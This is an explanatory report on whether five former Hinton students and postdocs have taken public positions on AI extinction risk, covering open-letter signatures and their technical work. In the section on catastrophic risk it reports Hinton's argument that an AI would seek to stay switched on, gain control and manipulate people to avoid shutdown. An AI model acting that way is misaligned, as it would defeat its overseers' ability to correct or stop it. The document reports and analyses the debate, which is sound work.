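# Hinton-trained researchers who say little in public about AI risk: Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani, Salakhutdinov and Ba

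## Who are these researchers, and what would count as a stance on AI risk?

Volodymyr Mnih, Alex Graves, Zoubin Ghahramani, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Jimmy Ba are machine-learning researchers who trained under Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI. Their later employers include Google, Apple, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Since 2023, Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but these five former students and postdocs have seldom figured in the debate that followed. Whether each of them can fairly be called silent depends partly on what they have said in public and partly on what counts as taking a stance.

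### Hinton and his warning

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strength of the connections until its outputs are correct. Hinton spent his career on such networks, much of it at the University of Toronto. In 1986 he proposed a way to predict the next word in a sequence. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (CBS News) describes this idea as the foundation of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Hinton joined Google in 2013 and later won the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and a Nobel Prize, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025).

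In May 2023, aged 75, Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, attributes the decision to his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in 2023 that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, and added in April 2025 that he had wanted to speak openly, without ties to a large technology company. These accounts are broadly compatible, since he was past the usual retirement age and had a new fear about a subject in which his employer had a stake.

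It has become harder to state how likely Hinton thinks the worst outcome is, because his figures from autumn 2026 conflict. On 9 September the BBC asked him about a claim from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 has more of the same interview in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). There Hinton calls it silly to put the chance at only 1%, and says he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps within ten or fewer.

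A month later, Hinton defended the numbers against Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had called all his predictions wrong. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, gives Hinton's figure as 10% to 20% over the coming decades. Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. On 21 October, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in the headline as seeing "a 1% chance it will destroy us", and as denying that he was a doomer.

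His latest number, 1%, is inconsistent with what he told the BBC six weeks earlier, because the overall chance of extinction cannot be 1% if the chance within ten years is 10%. He may have changed his mind or had a narrower question in view, or a qualifier may have been dropped, since in 2025 he had said that the chance of an AI takeover was very likely *more than* 1%, but these are guesses. His next interview does not settle the matter. When Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked him in November whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that." The fairest reading of his 2026 statements is a loosely held estimate of about 10%, with the 1% figure as an unexplained exception.

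The numbers also refer to different events. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Hinton put the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". A takeover would not necessarily kill anyone. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton hopes for AI with something like a maternal instinct: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." In that scenario, people have permanently lost control but are still alive. Any comparison of a former student's opinion with Hinton's therefore has to specify which of Hinton's opinions it uses.

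### The five researchers

| Researcher | Hinton's role | When | Other formative advisers | Main posts | Latest post on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volodymyr Mnih | Doctoral supervisor | Doctorate 2013 | Csaba Szepesvári (master's, Alberta) | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Alex Graves | Postdoctoral host | Early 2010s | Jürgen Schmidhuber (doctorate, 2008) | DeepMind; NNAISENSE | NNAISENSE (2023) |
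| Zoubin Ghahramani | Postdoctoral host | 1995–1998 | Michael Jordan (doctorate, MIT, 1995) | University College London; Cambridge; Uber; Google | Google DeepMind; Cambridge |
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | Doctoral supervisor | Doctorate 2009 | Joshua Tenenbaum (postdoc, MIT) | Toronto; Carnegie Mellon; Apple; Meta | Carnegie Mellon |
| Jimmy Ba | Doctoral supervisor | Doctorate 2018 | Brendan Frey and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (earlier degrees, Toronto) | Toronto; co-founder of xAI | xAI, until February 2026 |

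The last column is the least reliable, because researchers at this level change employers often and do not always announce it. A move during 2026 could have made any of its entries out of date.

"Hinton-trained" covers two kinds of training here. Mnih, Salakhutdinov and Ba wrote their doctoral theses under Hinton, which normally means spending years on problems the supervisor helped choose. Graves and Ghahramani took their doctorates elsewhere and came to Toronto with their research interests already formed. Graves had studied with Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of what came before), and he worked on these networks both before and after he met Hinton. Ghahramani came from the group of Michael Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning. It could be at least as accurate to call Graves a student of Schmidhuber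 and Ghahramani a student of Jordan as to call them students of Hinton.

The five cases are also not entirely separate. Salakhutdinov helped train Ba before Ba began a doctorate with Hinton, so Ba is partly a second-generation student of Hinton's as well as a direct one. Some of the five also stayed close to Hinton long after their training ended. Ghahramani moved in 1998 to the Gatsby Unit, the research centre Hinton had just founded at University College London, and joined Google in 2020, while Hinton was still there. Mnih works at DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014.

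Ba was the last of the five to finish training with Hinton, in 2018, and Hinton says he changed his views on AI risk in 2023. None of them could have learned his present warning during their training, because he did not yet hold it in its present form. They encountered it later, as colleagues or through the news. So whether they agree or disagree with it, their position would neither come from their training nor break with it.

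### What makes a risk catastrophic

Here, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. It includes extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes humanity to die out. Such harm could come about in two ways, and Hinton worries about both.

One risk is that people misuse the technology. Kennedy notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of malign actors using AI to make biological weapons. In the BBC interview, Hinton listed risks ranging from cyberattacks to a lethal virus that AI might develop.

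The other route does not require anyone to have bad intentions. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's argument that an AI system may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. On this reasoning, a capable system that is given a goal breaks it into intermediate steps, as any planner must. Some steps help with nearly every goal, above all staying switched on and gaining more control over one's surroundings. People can switch the system off, so they are an obstacle to its goal, and a system that cares mainly about that goal has no reason of its own to spare them. The system would not need a body. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, reports Hinton's prediction that such systems would talk people out of switching them off, and in 2026 Hinton told the BBC that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to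 people".

Much of what researchers say about the dangers of AI concerns harms other than human extinction. A hiring program may rank women below equally qualified men, firms may replace clerks or programmers with software, and cheap fake news may swamp an election. These harms are real, and some are already here, but a person can think about them without having an opinion on whether AI might kill everyone, and vice versa. So a speech on bias is not evidence, either way, of the speaker's view on extinction.

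The line between catastrophic risk and other harms is not always clear. Mass persuasion could mean a campaign consultant spreading misinformation, or an AI manipulating people to keep itself running as part of a takeover. The sensible test is the outcome the speaker has in mind. A warning that AI-made falsehoods could end in the collapse of human control is a remark about catastrophic risk, but a worry about a spoiled election is not. The word "safety" is more ambiguous because engineers apply it to everything from rude chatbots to extinction, so a researcher who says only that AI must be safe has not specified which kind of risk they mean.

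### A scale of public stance

A public stance is a traceable statement, signature or act by which a person takes a position on catastrophic risk. People go on record to very different degrees, and five levels are enough to describe the differences.

1. No statement found. A search turns up nothing from the person on the subject.
2. General remarks on responsible AI. The person says that AI should be safe, fair or beneficial, but not whether it could cause a catastrophe.
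3. A specific view on catastrophic risk. The person says that the danger is serious or overblown, how likely it is, or how it would come about.
4. A signature. The person puts their name to a public text on catastrophic risk, such as the CAIS statement of May 2023, a single sentence that calls reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority.
5. Sustained advocacy. The person comes back to the subject for months or years and tries to change what governments, companies or the public do about it.

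A public stance begins at the third level. This report counts someone who has given a dozen speeches about responsible AI but never mentioned catastrophe as silent, because almost every company uses the phrase "responsible AI" and using it doesn't show what a person thinks about human survival.

Hinton is plainly at the top. In autumn 2026 alone, he spoke at a briefing for US senators, gave the interviews above, and joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack.

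The levels measure how far a person has gone in public, not how worried the person is. Huang has said that Hinton's 10% to 20% is "not grounded on science". That view is as specific as Hinton's but opposes it, so the direction of a stance needs recording as well as its level. The levels are also only roughly ordered. A signature takes a minute and commits the signer only to someone else's words, whereas an hour's interview may reveal far more about what a person thinks. If someone has both signed and spoken, the account should include both.

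Actions are hard to interpret. People leave companies for money, health, boredom or a quarrel with the boss, so a resignation isn't evidence of a view on extinction until the person who resigned explains it. Without the interviews Hinton gave in May 2023, his own departure would have looked like the ordinary retirement of a 75-year-old vice president. An unexplained departure therefore does not count as a stance. Neither does a forecast that AI will soon become very powerful, unless the forecaster also discusses what that would mean for people. Being one of hundreds of authors on a company's technical report is very weak evidence of a person's views, even if the report has a chapter on safety.

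People may also say different things in public and in private. According to 凤凰网, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully with the press to sound reasonable, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Coxon names nobody, and one man's account of private conversations is weak evidence about an industry. Still, it is enough reason not to treat a person's level on the scale as a measure of what they believe.

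### What a failed search is worth

"No statement found" is the weakest entry on the scale because searches miss much of what researchers say. They speak on conference panels, in seminars and on podcasts, often with no transcript, and automatic transcripts garble names like Mnih and Salakhutdinov. "Graves" is an ordinary English word and "Ba" is two letters long, so a search for either returns many irrelevant results. Social media posts can be hidden behind logins or deleted.

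Even Hinton's statements are reported inconsistently, though he is a Nobel laureate and one of the most quoted scientists alive. 凤凰网 retold, in Chinese, an American article about a British television interview with him. Within two days, reports disagreed about whose estimate Hinton had endorsed. The Chinese report credits the 10% claim to Coxon, while The News International credits it to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. If this can happen to a prominent interview, an aside by Graves at a workshop could be lost altogether.

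The weakness is greater at some levels than at others. Lists of signatories are public and searchable by name, so a missing name usually means that the person did not sign, though it doesn't show that anyone asked them to. Sustained advocacy is hard to miss because advocates want an audience. The entry most likely to be wrong is one saying that a person has expressed no specific view, because one answer to an audience question would be enough to disprove it.

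## Which of them signed the public statements on AI risk?

Since 2015, researchers and campaigners have published a series of open letters about the dangers of AI. No confirmed signature by Mnih, Graves, Salakhutdinov or Ba has turned up on any of them, and the only possible one by Ghahramani is on a set of principles from 2017. This result is firmer for the CAIS statement of 2023 and a 2025 call for AI "red lines", because long lists of their signers are still available. For the other letters, either only a short list of prominent signers survives or the names no longer load.

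### The letters of 2015 to 2017

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI development, organised the earliest of these letters. The letter had over 70 signers by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reported that the letter followed a private conference that the institute and CSER had held.

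Signers committed themselves to very little. They agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The text mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it and now dismisses Hinton's estimates as unscientific, and the two positions are consistent.

Hinton also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He is listed among 86 prominent signers, along with seven people from DeepMind, where Mnih and Graves then worked. None of the five is on that list, but it covers only about 1% of the more than 8,000 people who signed, and the page that the Future of Life Institute (2016) set up for the full list now displays only its rules for verifying signatures. The 86 include several graduate students, so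 the organisers did not choose purely by fame, and they seem to have picked mostly people they already knew. A missing name is therefore weak evidence that someone did not sign, even for people who might have been expected on the list.

The next letter concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. AI researchers issued it on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference, and Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against such weapons, reproduced it. Signers wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They feared that the weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill a particular ethnic group. Such misuse could kill people on a very large scale, but someone could sign because of what armies may do with drones and still think the idea of AI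 escaping human control absurd. A signature would therefore be a poor guide to anyone's view of Hinton's present warning.

Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Hinton among the notable signers. Stop Killer Robots printed a shorter list that includes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but none of the five researchers. The official signatories page, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), no longer displays names.

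Two years later Hinton helped write a Canadian version. Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to make Canada the 20th country to support a ban in *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*. More than 650 people signed it. Ba was then finishing his doctorate under Hinton in Toronto, so he is more likely to have seen this letter than any of the other weapons letters, but it is unclear whether he signed it.

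Catastrophic risk first appeared explicitly in these texts in 2017, after a conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Most cover topics such as privacy, shared prosperity and the transparency of courts. Under Principle 21, however, people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophe or extinction, with an effort "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

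Principle 21 says that efforts to address AI risks should be "commensurate" with their expected impact. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can sign it, and so can someone who thinks the expected impact is close to nothing and deserves little effort. A signature therefore puts the signer on record that such risks belong on the agenda, but doesn't show how large the signer thinks they are.

The Asilomar list appears to include an entry under Ghahramani's name. The posts it gives match those in the University of Cambridge's profile *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS*, which dates from his years as deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The official page no longer displays its signers, so the signature remains unconfirmed. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) does not list Ghahramani, Ba, Graves or Hinton, but it does list Stephen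 Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director. As Cave's colleague, Ghahramani could easily have heard of the principles and added his name afterwards. If the entry is genuine, "silent" is slightly too strong a word for him, since he would have endorsed planning for catastrophe some six years before Hinton's public change of mind.

### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding text. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent early signers, including Elon Musk. The organisers soon had to pause the list because of high demand, according to a copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* that circulated online. Unofficial sites, such as Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the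 Letter* (2023), preserve some of the early names, but the full list eventually reached 31,810. It is unresolved whether any of the five signed.

Even a confirmed absence from the letter would be hard to interpret, because the letter asked for a specific policy, a six-month pause. A researcher who feared extinction could still have refused to sign because they thought the pause was too short to help, could not be enforced, or would let less careful developers catch up.

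The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is by contrast a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show publicly how many experts shared that concern. The sentence contains no policy, date or probability. Signing it still commits a person to more than signing Asilomar did, because someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy cannot honestly call preventing it a global priority.

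That makes this list the most useful one here, and it is also one of the best preserved. A copy from October 2024 has several hundred names, and none of the five is among them. Nobody on it has any of their surnames, so they are not listed under nicknames such as "Russ" or "Vlad". The copy ends with a "Show More" button, so it may be missing some names. Ba's is unlikely to be one of them, because the Center put well-known people near the top. Two of his fellow founders of xAI are 11th and 30th, while the last names shown are mostly professors with little public profile. A later copy, from January 2026, does not help because it shows only about 50 prominent signers.

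Missing the release is not much of an excuse either, because the page had a form anyone could use to ask to be added, even a year later.

### Statements since 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI systems and their developers must not cross. A May 2026 copy of its *Individual Signatories* list has several hundred entries, including Tom Schaul, Victoria Krakovna and Georg Ostrovski of Google DeepMind, but none of the five researchers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the other Turing Award winner who campaigns on extinction risk, are also missing. Either the cause's two most famous advocates did not sign or the list is incomplete, and in both cases the absence of the five is weak evidence of their views.

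Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, CBS News reported, but whether any of the five did is unresolved. The Future of Life Institute dates the statement 22 September 2025, although *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online overview, places it in October. Signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference may be slight for a laboratory whose declared aim is to build such a system soon. The statement had more than 700 signers on release, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter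 calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*, and the Institute's count later passed 134,000.

In March 2026 the Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Given these stated aims, signing it would express concern about work, dignity and power at least as much as about survival. No known evidence connects any of the five with the declaration or with the autumn 2026 call, which Hinton joined, for an international standards body, but no full list of signatories has been found for either text.

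The table sets out how far the check of the five names reaches. The counts are the organisers' own.

| Statement | Signatures | Names open to inspection | Result for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and beneficial AI, 2015 | Over 8,000 | 86 prominent signers only | None among the 86 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2015 | 20,171 | Prominent signers only | None on the short list |
| Canadian weapons letter, 2017 | Over 650 | The five authors only | Unresolved |
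| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 5,720 | None on the official page | Ghahramani possible, unconfirmed; others unresolved |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | Partial unofficial copies | Unresolved |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Several hundred listed | Long list, October 2024 | None |
| AI red lines, September 2025 | Several hundred listed | Long list, May 2026, perhaps incomplete | None |
| Superintelligence, autumn 2025 | 134,015 | Prominent signers in press reports | Unresolved |
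| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | No count found | None | Unresolved |

### Colleagues who signed

The CAIS list suggests that Google DeepMind, Mnih's employer, did not stop its staff from signing, at least in 2023, so a ban is unlikely to explain why his name is missing. Its chief executive, Hassabis, signed, and so did its co-founder Shane Legg and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. More than 50 people on the list gave Google DeepMind as their employer, many of them research scientists and engineers without a public profile.

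Most people who worked at Google DeepMind are not on the list, though. Fifty signatures show that signing was permitted and fairly common there, but they do not show that it was expected. A middle-ranking manager might still have felt less free to sign than the chief executive or a junior engineer.

The comparison is closest for Ba, who had colleagues who signed at both places where he worked. At xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu signed as co-founders, but neither Ba nor Musk, the head of the company, did. At the University of Toronto, at least five computer science professors signed, including Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud and Chris Maddison. It is hard to believe that Ba never heard of the statement, since Hinton, his doctoral supervisor, was first on the list and so many people around him signed. If he had heard of it, his absence could reflect disagreement, a dislike of open letters or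 inattention, and the list doesn't show which.

People at Salakhutdinov's and Ghahramani's institutions signed too, though fewer of them. They included Vincent Conitzer and Norman Sadeh of Carnegie Mellon, David Krueger and Samuel Albanie, who were then at Cambridge, and James Manyika, the Google executive in charge of research, technology and society. Meta was the exception among the big developers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Salakhutdinov later worked for Meta, but he was not there in May 2023, so the company's attitude cannot explain why he didn't sign then.

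### What a missing name leaves open

Organisers publish the names of people who signed but not of everyone they approached, so a missing name could mean that someone read the text, disagreed and declined, or that they never opened the email. Invitations probably mattered most for the letters that grew out of conferences, where attendees knew the drafters and had often discussed the wording. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact, but this only verified people who had already agreed and did not record anyone who refused.

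A statement's wording can deter people who share the fear behind it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, both signed the CAIS statement, which called extinction risk from AI a global priority. Futurism's *Steves Unite* named both among the notable absentees from the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing it. In 2023, Musk signed the call for a pause in March but not the milder CAIS statement in May, so anyone who saw only one of those two lists would have misjudged his views.

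A name can also be listed in error. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them, but it contacts only some signers directly, and it gives an address for people who find their names on a letter by mistake. This is another reason to treat the Asilomar entry for Ghahramani as uncertain until he or the Institute confirms it.

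## What have Mnih, Graves and Ghahramani built, and what have they said about risk?

Much is on record about what the three researchers who went to Google DeepMind built, but almost nothing about whether they think it is dangerous. No remark by Mnih on AI safety has turned up. Graves's surviving remarks are about how his systems work and what good they might do. Ghahramani has said that AI research should continue to benefit humanity, and he spent five years helping to run a Cambridge centre that studies the future of AI. But nothing traceable shows whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.

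### Mnih and the deep Q-network

For his doctoral thesis, Mnih trained neural networks to pick out roads and buildings in aerial photographs. At DeepMind he turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. He is the first author of a 2015 paper in *Nature* on the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Graves is also one of the paper's 19 authors.

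For each move it could make, DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from making move *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. A program with the true values could play perfectly by always choosing the move with the highest value. DQN's estimates come from a neural network that takes in the last four screen images and outputs one number for each possible joystick move.

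The network learns by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one. After a move, the program knows the reward *r* that followed and the new situation *s′*, which gives it a learning target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the estimated value of the best move *a′* in the new situation. The discount γ (gamma), which was 0.99 in the *Nature* paper, makes later rewards count for less, so a point 100 moves away is worth about 37% of a point now. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 2, the move earns 1 point, and the estimate for the best next move is 3. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and training adjusts the network's connections to bring the estimate of 2 closer to it. Over millions of moves, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the later points they made possible.

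Researchers had known this rule since the 1980s, but it tended to fail when they combined it with neural networks. Successive screens in a game look almost alike, so the network would adapt to whatever was happening at the moment and lose what it had learned elsewhere. It also supplied its own targets, so every adjustment shifted the target along with the estimate, and errors could feed on themselves. Mnih and his colleagues added a store of past experience to deal with the repetitive screens and a separate target network to hold the targets still. Training then ran in a loop:

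1. The program picks the move with the highest estimated value, but sometimes moves at random to discover new options.
2. It stores the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation in a memory of about a million recent experiences.
3. It draws 32 experiences at random from this memory, which mixes together many different moments of play.
4. It computes the target for each of them with an older, frozen copy of the network, and adjusts the current network towards those targets.
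5. After every 10,000 adjustments, it replaces the frozen copy with the current network.

The team tried the same design and settings on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them. In more than half, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and random moves almost never led to a reward it could learn from.

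The *Nature* paper also measured how much each addition contributed. In shortened training runs on Breakout, a game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the full system scored about 317 points. It scored about 241 without the separate target network and only about 10 without the replayed experience. The target network mattered more in some other games.

In Breakout, DQN also learned to dig a tunnel through the wall first, so that the ball would bounce around behind it and clear the bricks from the back. This resembles, on a small and harmless scale, Hinton's worry that a capable AI with a goal could find useful intermediate steps that nobody specified. But a program that deals only with a paddle and some bricks cannot make plans about being switched off. Building DQN doesn't show whether a researcher thinks far more capable agents would be dangerous or easy to control.

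Mnih continued this work, and in 2016 he led the development of a method that replaced the memory of past play with many copies of the agent playing at once, which also gave the network varied situations to learn from.

### Graves, from speech to external memory

Graves studied theoretical physics before he took up neural networks. His early work included speech recognition, where a second of recorded speech is divided into about a hundred short slices of sound but corresponds to only ten or fifteen letters of text. To train a network in the usual way, someone would have to mark which slices belong to which letter. In 2006 Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that needs only the recording and its transcript.

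For every slice, the network assigns a probability to each letter and to a "blank", which stands for no letter. A path is one symbol chosen for each slice. To turn a path into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If a dash represents the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "-c-a-tt" both become "cat". The blank also preserves double letters, since "ll" becomes a single l but "l-l" becomes two.

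The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that collapse to it, and the probability of one path is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. Take a recording of just two slices, in each of which the network gives the letter a probability 0.6 and the blank probability 0.4. Three paths produce the text "a":

- "aa", with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- "a-", with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
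- "-a", with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The total is 0.84, and training adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct transcript. A real recording has far too many paths to list, but many paths share beginnings or endings, and the algorithm computes each shared part only once. A weakness of CTC is that it treats the choices of symbol in different slices as independent once the network has processed the sound, so engineers often add a separate model of which words tend to follow which.

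Graves mostly used CTC with long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network with internal gates that control what it keeps and discards. His biography in *The End of Human Magic* (2018), a public talk announcement from the London gallery Drawing Room, credits him with the first recurrent network to win pattern recognition contests, in connected handwriting in 2009. It adds that Google used CTC and LSTM together for speech recognition on smartphones. In Toronto, Graves worked with Hinton and Abdel-rahman Mohamed on networks with several stacked LSTM layers. In 2013 they reported an error rate of 17.7% on a standard test of recognising the basic sounds of English, the lowest recorded at the time.

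At DeepMind, Graves worked on giving neural networks a separate memory. An ordinary recurrent network has to store information in the same units that do its computing. The neural Turing machine, which Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced in 2014, adds a table of numbers that the network can read from and write to. It is named after Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

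A conventional computer reads one memory location at a time. This makes learning difficult, because a network learns through small adjustments and there is nothing in between reading row 7 and reading row 8. The neural Turing machine reads a little from every row at once. At each step the network gives each row *i* of the memory *M* a weight *w(i)*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and it reads the weighted average:

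r = Σ w(i) × M(i)

If row 7 has a weight of 0.9, the result is mostly row 7's content. The network writes by partly erasing each row and then adding new content, again in proportion to the weights. It can set the weights by content, favouring rows that resemble a search pattern, or by location, moving on from the row it used last. Because all these operations are smooth, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to any connection would affect the final answer.

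In one experiment, the neural Turing machine had to reproduce a sequence of random binary patterns after reading all of it. After training on sequences of up to 20 patterns, it copied sequences of 50 almost without error, while an LSTM failed soon after 20. The difference suggests that the neural Turing machine had learned to write each pattern in the next row of its memory, go back to the start, and read the rows in order, a procedure that does not depend on the sequence's length.

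The team then built a more elaborate successor. Wayne and Graves (2016) report in *Differentiable neural computers* that it answered questions about artificial stories, family trees and a map of the London Underground, and solved a block puzzle through reinforcement learning.

Graves had left DeepMind by August 2023, when he and three colleagues at NNAISENSE, a Swiss company that Schmidhuber co-founded, published a paper on Bayesian flow networks. By September 2025 he was at InstaDeep, a London-based AI company owned by the German drug maker BioNTech. Neither company is a leading developer of frontier AI, so for all or nearly all of the time since Hinton's warning, Graves has worked outside the laboratories it mainly concerns.

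Bayesian flow networks generate new data, such as text, images or protein sequences. Graves (2025), in *Advancing AI with Bayesian Flow Networks*, traces the idea to 2010, when he was working with models that produce items in a fixed order and settle each one before moving to the next. He wanted a model that could gradually become more confident about all the items together. In his explanation of the method, Alice knows the true data and sends Bob a series of messages that start vague and become clearer. Bob starts with an uninformative guess and revises it after each message by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the old belief by how well the new evidence fits and rescales the result. The neural network takes Bob's beliefs about all the items at once as input and learns how the items depend on each other.

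InstaDeep now uses the approach in biology. Graves and nine co-authors wrote a paper on protein sequence modelling, which the company lists under February 2026. Other versions of the method generate antibodies and molecules.

### Ghahramani and uncertainty

Bayes's rule is also central to the work of Ghahramani, who mainly studies how machines should reason with incomplete information. A probabilistic model describes how hidden causes might have produced the data, then infers the probable causes from the data. It gives a probability for each possible answer, which is more informative than a single best guess.

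His work with Hinton in the 1990s shows how this operates. In 1996 they described a way to fit a *mixture of factor analysers*. Applied to images of handwritten digits, for example, such a model assumes that each image belongs to one of several clusters and that a few hidden factors, such as slant or thickness, account for most of the variation within a cluster:

x = μ + Λz + noise

Here *x* is the image, *μ* is the average image of its cluster, *z* is the hidden factors, and *Λ* (lambda) is how strongly each factor affects each pixel. The images come without labels for their clusters or factors. The program starts with rough settings, calculates the probable cluster and factors of each image, refits the settings to those probabilities, and repeats. Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the program can get stuck at a solution that is not the best.

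Many models are too complicated for exact calculation. If a process switches between two modes that nobody can observe, then after 100 steps it has 2 to the power of 100 possible histories, about 10 to the power of 30. In 2000, Ghahramani and Hinton published a paper on such *switching state-space models*. They used a variational method, which replaces the exact answer with the closest one in a simpler family. The method finds this answer by maximising a number that can never exceed the log-probability of the data under the model. The gap between that number and the log-probability measures how far the simpler answer is from the exact one. They tested the method on breathing measurements from a patient with sleep apnoea, whose breathing changes between distinct patterns.

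Ghahramani later worked on measuring uncertainty in ordinary neural networks. Hinton's group in Toronto had introduced dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In 2016 he and his doctoral student Yarin Gal showed that if the random switching continues after training, running the same input many times gives a rough measure of the network's uncertainty. The more the answers vary, the higher the uncertainty, and a person should check cases where they vary widely.

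Estimating uncertainty is useful for safety in the engineering sense, because a medical program that can flag doubtful scans is better than one that is always confident. It is less relevant to Hinton's main fear, because accurate estimates might not make a system any safer if it pursues something people do not want.

Ghahramani has also held far more senior posts than Mnih or Graves. After the Gatsby Unit he became a professor at Cambridge, and in 2014 he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought in 2016. He became Uber's chief scientist, moved to Google in 2020 and a year later took charge of Google Brain, the research laboratory where Hinton also worked. He led it until Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023, then became a vice president of Google DeepMind while keeping his chair at Cambridge. He also led the British government's review of the country's computing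 needs, published in 2023. He ran Hinton's laboratory in the two years before Hinton resigned and could easily have heard Hinton's concerns directly, though nothing on record shows that the two discussed them.

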